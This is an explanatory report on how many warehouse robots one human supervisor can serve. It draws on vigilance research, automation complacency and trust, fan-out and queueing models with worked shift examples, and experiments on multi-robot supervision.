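# Can one human supervisor keep up with the decisions that warehouse robots escalate?

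## What a supervisor of warehouse robots decides, and two ways to fail

Warehouse robots move, pick and sort goods in distribution centres. Mobile robots carry shelves, bins or parcels across the floor, while picking arms lift items with suction cups or grippers and place them on a conveyor or in a box. Cameras and software direct most of this work without human help, but the software cannot handle some cases, such as a package of a new shape, two parcels stuck together or a burst box. The robot then stops or puts the item aside, and the case is passed to a person, which is called an escalation. A supervisor is a person who answers escalations from several robots, either on the warehouse floor or from a distant office.

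Warehouses want one supervisor to cover many robots because that saves labour. Researchers have seldom measured warehouse supervisors at work, so it is hard to tell whether one person can do this. Much of the evidence comes from related settings such as cockpits, industrial control rooms, laboratories and self-driving cars.

### From a failed pick to a restart

Plus One Robotics supplies vision software for picking arms and employs remote supervisors, whom it calls crew chiefs. Its account *Full Circle, from Order-Filling to Filling POs* describes an ordinary escalation. An arm reaches for a bundled extension cord, but the cord has too little surface for the suction cup to grip. After a couple of tries, the arm stops and a request arrives in a supervisor's web browser with an alert sound. The supervisor sees a flat cardboard label strapped across the bundle and clicks on it. The arm picks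 the cord up at that spot and carries on.

Here the failed grip revealed the problem, but software can also stop an arm before it tries a pick. Erik Nieves, the company's chief executive, explained in Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving* that the software requests help whenever the vision system's confidence in a pick falls below a threshold. Kaipa, Kankanhalli-Nag and colleagues used the same principle for picking parts out of mixed bins. Their system estimates how well each part matches what the camera shows, and calls a remote person when the match is too uncertain. Neither trigger catches an arm that lifts two parcels as one with high confidence and a firm grip. Plus One puts a second camera over the area where parcels land, partly to catch that error.

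The request then joins a queue. In *Robots Work, People Rule*, Suay, Majumdar and Grollman describe how this worked at Plus One, where they were engineers. Failures from many robots enter the queue, and one or more crew chiefs answer by looking at the same image as the robot and clicking on the best item to pick. Waiting time runs from when the request arrives until a person turns to it, and handling time runs from then until the person finishes.

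A later company account, Plus One Robotics' *From Human-in-the-Loop to AI-in-the-Loop*, puts the average round trip at about 10 seconds. Moving the image from the warehouse to the cloud takes about 4 seconds, and the crew chief takes the other 6. That leaves no separate time for waiting, so either a crew chief was nearly always free or the 6 seconds include some time in the queue. The average also doesn't show how long the slowest answers took, and those matter most to a supervisor who has fallen behind.

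Some warehouses avoid the stop. At certain parcel carriers, when Plus One's software detects a double pick, the conveyor runs backwards and drops both parcels into a reject bin. An employee sorts them out later while the arm keeps working. Brightpick's *How Reliable Is Robotic Picking in Real Warehouse Operations?* describes a similar arrangement, in which the robot can carry the whole container to a person at a picking station. The case still needs a human decision, but the robot doesn't stand idle waiting for it.

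### Watching, answering and clearing

Supervising warehouse robots can mean watching for faults they don't report, answering the requests they send, or going to a machine to clear a problem. One person may do all three in an hour, and each job makes different demands on them.

Watching requires steady attention to scenes where little happens. DC Velocity, a logistics magazine, describes floor staff nicknamed "water spiders", who dart around the building looking for jams and dropped packages. The remote crew chief in Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief* also watches, with a live feed of a robot arm on a second monitor. The company relies on crew chiefs to notice spilled packages and torn belts. These faults come with no audible alert, so the supervisor has to be looking to notice them.

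Each request interrupts the crew chief. A beep sounds, a still picture of a blue container appears, and the crew chief clicks "Empty" so that the robot moves on to the next container. The requests are small, but they arrive without context. Wong and Seet (2017), in *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision*, point out that a person who switches between robots must work out the new robot's situation each time. This probably takes little effort when one picture shows everything the supervisor needs, and more when a mobile robot has stopped in an aisle for reasons outside the camera's view.

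Some problems take a long time to resolve remotely. *Mixed Reality Outperforms Virtual Reality for Remote Error Resolution in Pick-and-Place Tasks* (2025) simulated a robot arm that had scattered objects around its workstation. The operator, wearing a headset, had to find every object, judge whether it was damaged, and steer the arm to discard or pack it. Other robots' requests would have to wait in the meantime.

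Someone has to be at the machine to clear it. A remote crew chief who sees a blown vacuum cup, or DVDs all over the floor, can only call someone in the building. The job then takes minutes, and Plus One attributes most of that time to the walk. Software can shorten the search. The British Footwear Association's *How robots solve challenging situations* describes a mobile picking robot, TORU, whose system sends floor staff a short tutorial showing where the robot is and how to fix it. The walking itself may do little harm. Wong and Seet cite research in which light to moderate exercise improved performance on simple detection tasks, though not reliably on problem-solving. The larger problem is that a supervisor who is clearing one machine is not watching the others or responding to their requests.

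### Terms for attention and trust

Vigilance decrement is the tendency of people to get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them. Suppose a supervisor watches camera feeds from a dozen robot arms overnight. She would spot a parcel sliding under a conveyor in the first ten minutes, but after an hour in which nothing has happened, she is more likely to miss it, even though she is still trying.

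Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than it needs because it usually works. A supervisor who has seen weeks of correct placements stops looking at the placement camera, and a run of parcels goes out with the labels face down. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it. The review also linked complacency to situations where other tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

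Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of advice, instead of checking for oneself. For example, the software might draw a box around the package it proposes to pick, and the supervisor might confirm it even though the box spans two parcels. Plus One is exploring a similar tool, a "pre-labeler" that would suggest answers to its crew chiefs. Researchers differ on how to distinguish automation bias from complacency. The 2010 review counts both wrong actions and missed ones as automation bias, whereas Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. The distinction matters in a warehouse because a supervisor can check a bad suggestion against the picture on the screen but has nothing to check when a robot fails without sending a request.

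The National Academies adopt the researcher Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen soon. For example, a supervisor perceives that arm 7 has stopped, understands that shrink-wrap is hiding the seam between two cartons, and expects arms 8 and 9, which are unloading the same delivery, to stop within minutes.

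Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. When trust exceeds that ability (overtrust), people rely on the automation where they should not, and when it falls short (distrust), they reject useful help. If a robot arm handles cartons well and plastic bags badly, a calibrated supervisor checks the bags but not the cartons. An overtrusting supervisor checks neither, and a distrustful one inspects every carton while the queue grows. Lee and See add that trust can respond too weakly to change. For example, new packaging might sharply cut an arm's success rate while the supervisor's opinion of the arm barely changes.

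### Too little to do, and too much

When requests are rare and the feeds look normal, a supervisor with too little to do stops checking and misses faults that no robot has reported. The same supervisor, given too much to do, lets escalations wait or approves them unread to empty the queue.

According to Wong and Seet, overloaded people may let their performance slide, settle for a workable choice instead of the best one, drop the less important tasks, or drop tasks at random, including important ones. Settling for a workable choice can be sensible. In a missile-control experiment they cite, participants under time pressure assigned missiles inefficiently but still met their objectives. A supervisor choosing among several pickable boxes loses little by taking the first good one, but judging a picture of a burst box just as hastily could send loose goods down the line.

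Better robots do not necessarily move a supervisor away from both failures. Nieves says one person could cover more robots if each intervention were shorter or if the robots made fewer requests. He expects little more from shortening interventions, since each already takes about six seconds. The other option is to reduce requests per robot, and a firm that does this has a reason to give each supervisor more robots.

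In a hypothetical warehouse, ten robot arms each send six requests an hour, so the supervisor answers 60. Better software cuts the rate to two per arm, and the supervisor now answers 20 an hour, with long gaps in which attention can drift. The firm then assigns the supervisor 30 arms, which brings the total back to 60. But the supervisor now has three times as many machines to watch for unreported faults and gets a third as many requests from each. Those requests are also likely to be harder, because the software now handles the easy ones. Surges, which are bursts of escalations from a shared cause, can also be larger. When a supplier changes its wrapping, for example, 30 arms may stop at once instead of 10.

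The two failures can therefore occur together. According to the 2010 review, complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention. That fits the supervisor of 30 arms better than the idle supervisor of 10, because with 30 arms she may be too busy answering requests to look at the robots that send none.

### In time, and right

Two tests apply to any supervisor's work: is the answer in time, and is it right?

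Whether a decision comes "in time" depends on what the delay holds up. Nieves says that his customers' arms must make at least 25 picks a minute. At that pace, an arm misses about four picks during a 10-second stop, and 75 if someone takes three minutes to walk to it. A parcel in a reject bin can wait much longer. If no robot reports a fault, the delay includes the time before anyone notices it.

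It is harder to measure whether a decision is correct. Plus One tested whether an AI system could replace crew chiefs, using 6,000 past requests with the crew chiefs' answers. On the examples held back for testing, the system chose the same package as the crew chief less than 30% of the time, but expert crew chiefs who reviewed its choices accepted 80% of them, because many pictures contain several reasonable next picks. Agreement with one person's answer is therefore a poor measure of correctness. A better measure is how often an answer leads to a successful pick at the first attempt, which the company reports is more than 95% of the time for its crew chiefs. But that figure comes from the company itself, and a successful pick can still be the wrong decision. When a box has burst, for example, the right decision is to stop and call someone. If the arm instead placed each loose item on the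 conveyor, every pick would succeed, but the sorting equipment downstream is built for whole parcels and could not sort the items.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of why this work is difficult is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about process plants and aircraft. She argued that a designer who tries to eliminate the human operator still leaves that person the tasks "which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are an arbitrary collection, often with little support for the operator, and they include the abnormal situations that require the most skill.

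Meanwhile, the operator's manual skills fade without use. So does the knowledge needed to diagnose faults, because people recall best what they use often. Operators who control a plant by hand also keep a mental picture of its current state. Some came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build one. An operator who only monitors the machine lacks that picture and has to act on minimal information when something fails quickly.

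Citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance research, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore need alarms to alert them to problems, but this leaves open who notices when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A robot's request for help is an alarm in her sense, so a fault that the robot doesn't report is an alarm failure.

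Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to warehouses. She advised automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and inexpensive. A picking arm can usually stop with only some picks lost, whereas an aircraft cannot stop in flight. She also observed that frequent alarms keep an operator practised. A crew chief who answers requests all day gets plenty of practice at choosing packages but very little at recognising a torn belt. Experience from before automation may make up for some of that missing practice for now. The crew chief in Plus One's account, for example, had earlier worked in a large fulfilment centre. But Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that their successors would not have those skills.

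The paper reasons from earlier studies and examples rather than an experiment of its own, so it gives the direction of the problem but not its size. It concludes, contrary to ordinary budgeting, that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, may need the most spending on training. Written procedures cannot replace that training, because they never cover every case and the operator is there to fill the gaps. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the point by treating the variability of human performance as an asset that procedures and automation depend on.

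Bainbridge closes by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not rushed, but are less effective under time pressure. A supervisor has more time to decide if the warehouse can set a difficult item aside than if the whole line stops behind it.

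## Models of how many robots one person can serve

A supervisor's workload depends on how many robots she covers, how often each one escalates a decision and how long she spends on each escalation. Fan-out models use the last two quantities to calculate the largest number of robots that one person can keep working. Queueing models use all three to estimate how long escalations wait when they arrive at irregular times. Neither model measures whether the supervisor's answers are right, so errors need a separate calculation.

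### Fan-out from neglect time and handling time

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich describe how a robot's performance declines when nobody attends to it. Its neglect time is how long it can run before performance drops below an acceptable minimum. A picking arm works normally until it needs help and stops, so its neglect time is the running time between one answer and the next escalation.

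Each robot takes up a share of the person's attention, equal to handling time divided by the sum of handling time and neglect time. Fan-out is the number of such shares that one person has to give:

fan-out = (neglect time + handling time) ÷ handling time

Suppose an arm runs for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of a supervisor's time. Each arm therefore takes up 30 seconds of her time in every 630-second cycle, or 4.8%, so the fan-out is 630 ÷ 30, or 21. If 21 arms stop in perfect rotation, she finishes with the last arm just as the first one stops again, so she is never idle.

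In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead divide activity time by handling time. Activity time runs from a person's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. It equals neglect time plus any handling time during which the robot keeps working. An arm that stands still during handling has an activity time of 600 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 20. This is consistent with the other formula's result of 21, because 20 arms are moving at any moment while the supervisor helps one more. If the arm keeps working while she decides, its activity time is 630 seconds and both formulas give 21. A car moves the whole time its driver steers but has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about 1.

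Olsen and Wood tested their equation on simulated robots searching a maze. Groups of eight people raced for cash prizes. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers took the average number in motion as the fan-out. Fan-out was about 1.5 for robots that stopped at the first obstacle, 2.9 for those that bounced off obstacles, and 5.1 for those that planned a path around nearby obstacles. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the planning robots reached 9.1. All three types had the same controls, so the equation predicts that activity time divided by fan-out should be the same for each. The results matched this prediction within the limits of the statistics, but the fit was worse when the robots needed so much attention that people could barely keep one moving.

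The researchers had first tried to measure neglect time by placing robots at random and timing how long they ran unaided. This overestimated how long people left the robots alone, because people redirected robots before the robots got stuck and gave short, safe goals to robots they did not trust. A warehouse could make the same mistake if it estimates neglect time from its robots' logs. If a supervisor checks every five minutes on an arm she does not trust, that arm takes more of her attention than its escalations alone would.

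### Why 21 is a ceiling

The figure of 21 depends on the arms stopping one after another, each exactly when the supervisor becomes free. Suppose instead that running and handling times vary randomly around the same averages, following an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones are rare. With 21 arms, the supervisor is then busy only 87% of the time, but a stopped arm waits an average of about 95 seconds for her. She is idle while every arm is running and cannot use that time to handle stops that haven't happened yet, so arms have to wait when several stop close together. On average, about 17 arms are running instead of 20.

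Handling time can also grow with the number of robots. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning an answer and communicating it to the robot. Choosing takes longer with more robots unless software picks the next one, and software can pick badly, for example by repeatedly presenting a robot with a broken wheel that the person would do better to abandon. Olsen and Goodrich expect the effort of understanding each new situation to limit fan-out most, however capable the robots become. Choosing and understanding should both add little time for picking arms, whose requests come from a queue with a picture attached. But if they added even 10 seconds to each escalation, fan-out would fall from 21 to 16.

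A higher fan-out does not always mean that more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next difficulty. An arm at half speed would run for about 20 minutes between escalations. Fan-out would rise to 41, but those 41 arms would pick about as many parcels as 21 arms at full speed.

The measured fan-outs also come from people working as hard as they could. In Olsen and Wood's earlier sessions, which had no races, some participants collected their pay without trying hard, and fan-out was lower. Nobody worked with the robots for more than two hours, but a warehouse needs a pace that its supervisors can sustain for a whole shift.

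In some settings the same number is a minimum. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a system for collecting demonstrations from which robots learn. Software carries out some segments of each task, and a person demonstrates the rest, controlling one robot at a time. The designers want to keep that person always busy, so the other robots must together produce work at least as fast as the person completes it. In the example above, the supervisor can clear 120 escalations an hour and each running arm produces six, so this would take at least 20 other robots, or 21 in total. The resulting queue of robots suits a team that is short of human time, but a warehouse that loses picks whenever an arm waits has to stay well below that number.

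### Adding waiting time to the formula

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that fan-out leaves out the time when a vehicle needs help and nobody is giving it. (A UAV is an unmanned aerial vehicle, or drone.) Some of this waiting occurs in a queue, while the operator deals with another vehicle. The rest occurs because the operator has lost situation awareness and has not noticed the problem. They add both to the handling time:

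fan-out = neglect time ÷ (handling time + waiting time) + 1

With no waiting, the example still gives 600 ÷ 30 + 1, or 21 robots. If each problem goes unnoticed for 30 seconds, the result falls by nearly half, to 600 ÷ 60 + 1, or 11.

In an experiment to measure real waits, 12 people each supervised four simulated aircraft on an attack mission, in two 30-minute sessions. Three people used each of four displays. The plainest was a table of text, and the most automated armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Handling took about 82 seconds on average and waits in the queue about 35 seconds, but problems that the operator had not noticed lasted about 264 seconds. Adding the waits cut the predicted capacity in the harder session by 36% with the most automated display and by up to 67% with the others.

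One display recommended schedule changes to prevent busy periods. Operators using it fixated on the recommendations, lost track of the other aircraft and ended up with long queues.

Counting unnoticed problems as lost capacity makes sense, because the researchers recorded them only when the operator was doing nothing else. But the formula overstates the capacity lost to waits in the queue. The supervisor is serving another robot during those waits, so the formula counts the same seconds twice. The waits also depend on the number of robots, so a firm has to measure them with one fleet before it can predict the capacity for another. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula as an upper limit rather than an exact prediction. Their percentages are unlikely to hold for picking arms, because they tested three people per display on a mission that ran several times faster than real time. Unnoticed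 waits should be rare for requests that come with a beep, but not for silent faults such as a torn belt.

### One shift, with assumed numbers

A queueing model calculates waiting time instead of requiring someone to measure it. In the simplest version, one supervisor answers escalations in the order they arrive. They arrive at random and independently of each other, and handling times follow an exponential distribution. Virtamo, in *Queueing Theory*, derives the mean wait:

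mean waiting time = mean handling time × load ÷ (1 − load)

Load here means offered load, which is escalations per hour multiplied by mean handling time in hours. When it is below 1, it equals utilisation, the share of working time the supervisor spends handling escalations. At 1 or above, she cannot keep up and the backlog keeps growing.

All inputs in the following example shift are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Real escalation rates vary widely between sites. Each robot escalates six times an hour, and each escalation takes 30 seconds on average. The robot sets the difficult item aside and keeps working.

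| Robots | Escalations per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait | Share waiting over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 50% | 30 seconds | 18% |
| 14 | 84 | 70% | 70 seconds | 38% |
| 18 | 108 | 90% | 270 seconds | 74% |

Going from 10 robots to 14 adds 40 seconds to the mean wait, while going from 14 to 18 adds 200. The supervisor uses her spare time to catch up after busy spells, and she has only a third as much of it with 18 robots as with 14. At 20 robots the load reaches 1 and she has no spare time left. At 21, the number the fan-out formula gave, 126 escalations arrive each hour and she can clear at most 120.

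A wait of 270 seconds may not matter for a parcel in a reject bin, but a firm that wants most answers within a minute would have to stop at 14 robots or fewer. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) recommends a similar margin for fleets of repair robots in space, with a planned load of at most about 0.6 to 0.7, because close to full load a burst of jobs or a few failed first attempts can make delays grow without limit. In that case robots, not a person, serve the queue, but the arithmetic is the same. Cummings and Mitchell give a separate, human reason for a margin, citing several studies in which operators did markedly worse above 70% utilisation.

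The result changes if each robot stops until the supervisor answers. A stopped robot cannot send another escalation, which helps limit the queue. If each robot runs for an average of 10 minutes between stops, the supervisor's utilisation with 14 robots is about 63% and the mean wait is about 36 seconds. Both figures are lower than in the table, but each robot stands still for about 66 seconds per escalation, including handling, and so loses about 10% of its working time. At the 25 picks a minute that Plus One's customers require, each stop loses about 27 picks. Robots that keep working until they get an answer wait about twice as long for it but lose no picks. A manager who compared two sites by average wait alone could therefore prefer the one that loses more work.

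This case also shows the double counting in Cummings and Mitchell's formula. With a 36-second wait, the formula gives a capacity of about 10 robots, although the supervisor is serving 14 and is free for more than a third of the shift.

### Sharing a queue between two people

Suppose two supervisors answer escalations from a single queue shared by 28 robots, which keep working while they wait for an answer. Each supervisor still has 14 robots' worth of work and a utilisation of 70%, but the mean wait falls from 70 seconds to about 29, and the share of escalations waiting over a minute falls from 38% to 17%. Waits are shorter because a shared queue prevents one supervisor from being idle while requests pile up for the other.

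The average wait in this case is the chance that everyone is busy divided by the spare capacity, a formula that *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* also uses. Both supervisors are busy when 58% of escalations arrive. Together they can clear 240 escalations an hour and receive 168, which leaves a spare capacity of 72 an hour. Dividing 0.58 by 72 gives an average wait of 0.008 hours, or 29 seconds.

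A firm could instead use the gain from pooling to add robots. Two supervisors could share 33 robots with a mean wait of about 64 seconds, compared with 70 seconds when each worked alone with 14. Remote centres that pool many supervisors can therefore assign more robots to each person than a warehouse with one supervisor can. The calculation assumes that either person can answer any robot equally well. That is plausible when they are judging pictures from similar robot arms, but less so on a warehouse floor, where the nearer person reaches a jam sooner.

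### When all the robots ask at once

The table assumes that robots escalate independently, which is not true in a surge. If a change of packaging makes all 14 robots escalate at once, a supervisor who takes 30 seconds per case needs 7 minutes to clear them all, or 28 minutes if the problem is unfamiliar and each case takes 2 minutes.

Those times assume that no other requests arrive meanwhile. If the robots keep sending their usual 84 an hour, only 30% of the supervisor's time is left for the backlog, and clearing a surge of 14 requests that take 30 seconds each takes about 23 minutes on average. With 18 robots, only 10% of the supervisor's time is left, and a surge of 18 requests takes about 90 minutes. Sharing a queue between two supervisors helps if the cause of the surge affects only some of the robots. If all 28 shared robots escalate together and no new requests arrive, the two supervisors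 take 7 minutes, the same as one supervisor with 14 robots.

Average utilisation can hide this risk. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measures how much human help a single robot needed while it collected training data on four handling tasks, and estimates from this that ten such robots would keep one operator busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The paper adds that these averages do not limit simultaneous alerts or waiting times. It proposes staggering the robots' work to reduce clashes, but does not test the idea. Staggering would do little against a surge, because the cause of a surge affects many arms at once.

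### Counting wrong approvals

Over 8 hours, 14 robots that each escalate six times an hour produce 672 decisions. Suppose the supervisor should refuse 2% of them, about 13, because the box has burst or the proposed pick covers two parcels. If she misses 30% of those, she wrongly approves about four. Both percentages are assumptions, like the other inputs to the shift.

This calculation does not include waiting time, and a change that shortens the queue can add errors. Suppose the supervisor halves her handling time to 15 seconds. Utilisation drops to 35% and the mean wait falls from 70 seconds to 8. If working faster raises the share of bad cases she misses from 30% to 60%, she makes about eight wrong approvals in the shift instead of four. A manager who tracks only response times would not see the extra errors.

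The figure of four is also based on the assumption that errors are independent. In a surge, 14 robots may each send a picture of the same unfamiliar package. A supervisor who recognises the problem can answer them all quickly, but if she misjudges the first picture she will probably misjudge the rest, which could produce more wrong approvals than three ordinary shifts do.

### Uneven cases, changing speed and other duties

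Handling times in a warehouse may vary more than they would under an exponential distribution. Suppose nine in ten escalations take 15 seconds and the tenth takes 165 because the supervisor has to steer an arm through a clean-up. The average is still 30 seconds and 14 robots still give a utilisation of 70%, but the mean wait rises from 70 seconds to about 114. *Queueing Problems with Solutions*, a set of worked exercises, has an example with a similar result, in which more irregular handling times make waits about one and a half times as long. A firm could avoid much of this extra waiting by passing long cases to someone else.

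The models also assume that people work at a constant speed. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) instead makes an operator's sensory and motor time depend on utilisation. In its model, the operator is fastest at one level of utilisation, and the system inserts rest periods to stop utilisation from rising too far above that level. In a busy queue, small changes in speed have a large effect on waiting time. If the supervisor of 14 robots slows from 30 to 35 seconds per escalation, her utilisation rises from 70% to 82% and the mean wait more than doubles, to about 156 seconds.

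The assumption that the supervisor has no other duties, such as walking to jams or watching camera feeds, may fit warehouses worst. If other work takes 15 minutes of every hour, the supervisor of 14 robots has 45 minutes left for 42 minutes of escalations. A 10-minute break lets about 14 requests build up, the same backlog as when every robot in the fleet escalates at once. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* allows for breaks by treating the operator as available for only part of the time. In a warehouse, someone else usually has to handle escalations while the supervisor is unavailable.

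Robots can create human work that escalation counts leave out. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulated robots carrying items around a hospital. Each trip required staff to load the robot, receive the delivery, coordinate and clean, and sometimes rescue the robot. This work rose from about 29 minutes a day with one robot to between 96 and 100 minutes with four, on a scale adjusted for hospital size. When the simulation scheduled the work, every robot fleet tested led to more late deliveries than human staff working without robots. Warehouse robots create different chores, so these figures do not apply to them, but a staffing plan based only on escalations would omit such work.

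### What happened when people took part

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested whether measurements made with one robot team size could predict the best team size. Twelve people directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze in 8-minute sessions. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map, which stood in for identifying something in a robot's camera image. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still in the maze at the end.

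The number of objects people collected rose as the team grew to six robots, then levelled off. But they lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. The best team size was therefore between four and six.

The researchers compared four existing ways of predicting that result, and none was consistent. The basic fan-out formula predicted a higher number when people had more robots during the measurement, because neglect time had changed. People with two robots kept adjusting routes, which cut the neglect periods short, while people with eight left the robots to reach their goals, which were also farther away. Handling time was only about 2 seconds shorter with eight robots than with two. Adding waiting time, as Cummings and Mitchell proposed, made the predictions more consistent but too low. A method that also accounted for how well the robots performed predicted three robots from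 most of the sessions and five from the others.

Crandall and Cummings then built a simulation that also modelled how people choose which robot to help. It predicted the number of objects collected fairly well, but was less accurate for team sizes further from the one measured. A warehouse that tests a supervisor with two arms and extrapolates to 14 would face the same difficulty. The problem may be smaller with picking arms, because they initiate the requests for help, whereas the maze robots needed a person to set every goal. They also estimated that people picked the most useful robot to help less often as the team grew. The worked shift doesn't include this mistake, because its supervisor takes the next request.

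*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) had one person guide four robots at once through tasks that involved pushing objects in clutter, a possible use for which is in warehouses. With a limit of 5 minutes per scene, twenty scenes could take 100 minutes of the operator's time if run one by one, but at most 25 minutes if run four at a time. The system waited an average of 15 seconds for the person's input, and the robots succeeded less often than when the person guided only one at a time. Waiting used up part of a robot's 5 minutes, which may explain some of the failures.

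A supervisor's awareness can also fall while the fleet's total output rises. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used fan-out theory to estimate the best fleet size for a simulated building inspection. Six experienced drone pilots then supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones through a headset. The total number of inspection points covered rose from about 198 with 5 drones to about 382 with 10 and about 482 with 15. During pauses in the simulation, with the display hidden, the pilots answered questions about which drones had stopped, why, and how many more would soon stop. Their average score fell from 0.86 with 5 drones to 0.63 with 10 and 0.61 with 15. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only six pilots and their scores varied widely.

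*Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, 2010) tested the effect of adding a second person. In a simulated search for explosives, 16 people worked alone and 32 worked in pairs. Each person or pair had either six bomb-finding robots or those six plus eight mine-sweepers. Because pairs had no more robots than people working alone, the study tests extra help, not the shared queue of 28 robots described above.

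A second person added little output. With six robots, pairs found about seven bombs in 20 minutes, and people working alone found five. With 14 robots, pairs cleared about 31 mines, and people working alone cleared 28. The researchers attribute the small gains to the task, because there were only five buildings to search and the remaining mines became harder to find. But with 14 robots, people in pairs reported 27% less time pressure, and each answered 42% more side questions from a simulated commander. In a warehouse, that spare attention could go to faults that robots do not report.

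Pairs in which one person ran most of the mine-sweepers also tended to clear more mines, though specialising in bomb-finding made no difference. This complicates the case for a shared queue, in which each person takes whatever comes next. If a site has both picking arms and mobile robots, a supervisor who handles only one kind might answer faster, but the queueing formula assumes that everyone answers equally fast.

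Whetten and colleagues also ran a simulation in which total performance peaked when the operator used only about half of her capacity. Two operators with five robots each outperformed one operator with ten, even after the pair lost 20% of its performance to communication. This result depends on the assumption that extra attention keeps improving the performance of a robot that is already working. A picking arm that has received the right answer gains nothing from a second one, so the one-half figure does not apply to warehouses. In a warehouse, the benefit of unused capacity would have to come from shorter waits, more careful decisions and time to check robots that have not requested help.

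## Laboratory experiments on monitoring reliable automation

A supervisor with spare time can catch an unreported fault only if she looks at the right robot and notices what is wrong. Psychologists have studied this kind of checking since the 1940s, mostly with volunteers watching simulated instruments. Some of their experiments resemble watching camera feeds for faults that no robot reports, while others are closer to judging a long series of requests that are nearly all routine.

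### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed German submarines on their screens, and they did so more often the longer they had been on watch. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that Norman Mackworth began studying the problem in 1943. He replaced the radar with a clock whose pointer moved one step each second and occasionally jumped two. Participants' only task was to press a button whenever they saw a double jump. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 double jumps every half-hour, or roughly one in every 150 movements, in sessions that usually lasted two hours.

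Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on tank crews. In later studies the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, compares results from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. In one, the detection rate fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it was only about 70% at the start and fell to just above 50%.

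Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes also reduced the decline markedly. Escalations might interrupt a supervisor's watch in a similar way. At 84 escalations an hour, one arrives about every 43 seconds, so long unbroken watches should occur mainly on quiet shifts. But she cannot watch the feeds while she answers an escalation.

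Detection also depends on the type of fault. People detect sounds more reliably than visual signals, and they miss brief signals more often than lasting ones. A supervisor would be more likely to miss a parcel slipping under a conveyor than a torn belt, which stays in view. People also do worse when they don't know where a signal will appear. They favour the parts of a display where signals are most likely, so a supervisor would tend to watch the arm that usually causes problems.

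Evidence on watching several displays is mixed. When Jerison gave people three displays, performance declined from the first signal on. Adams and his colleagues used 6 to 36 signal sources and found little or no decline over several hours, but their participants still missed many signals. A supervisor of 14 arms might therefore perform as well at the end of a shift as at the start and still miss many faults throughout.

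### Why detection falls

An observer can miss a signal because she cannot tell it from the background, or because she sees something odd but is not sure enough to report it. Signal detection theory measures these two causes separately. Sensitivity (d′) is the difference between the average impressions left by normal and faulty scenes, divided by the spread of those impressions. The criterion is how much evidence the observer needs before reporting a fault.

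Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether observers' sensitivity to signals or their willingness to report them changes during a watch. Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became more reluctant to report signals, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. In 1977 Swets concluded that observers consistently adopt a stricter criterion for reporting signals and that sensitivity often does not change. In 1995 See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that losses of sensitivity were common. *The vigilance decrement* raises a further possibility, that people stop attending to the display for part of the watch. They would then report fewer real signals and fewer false alarms, which is hard to distinguish from a combination of the other two changes.

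The causes call for different remedies. Sharper cameras raise a supervisor's sensitivity to faults but do little if she isn't paying attention. A break may restore her attention without making her more willing to stop a robot arm when she only suspects a fault.

### When nearly every answer is "approve"

Unlike a double jump of the clock, the picture in a request for help stays on the screen until the supervisor answers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between the brief signals in vigilance experiments and the images that radiologists and baggage screeners examine. But people still miss rare targets when they have time to look. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets that people missed was four times as high when only 1% of bags contained one as when half did. Radiologists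 and security officers show the same effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

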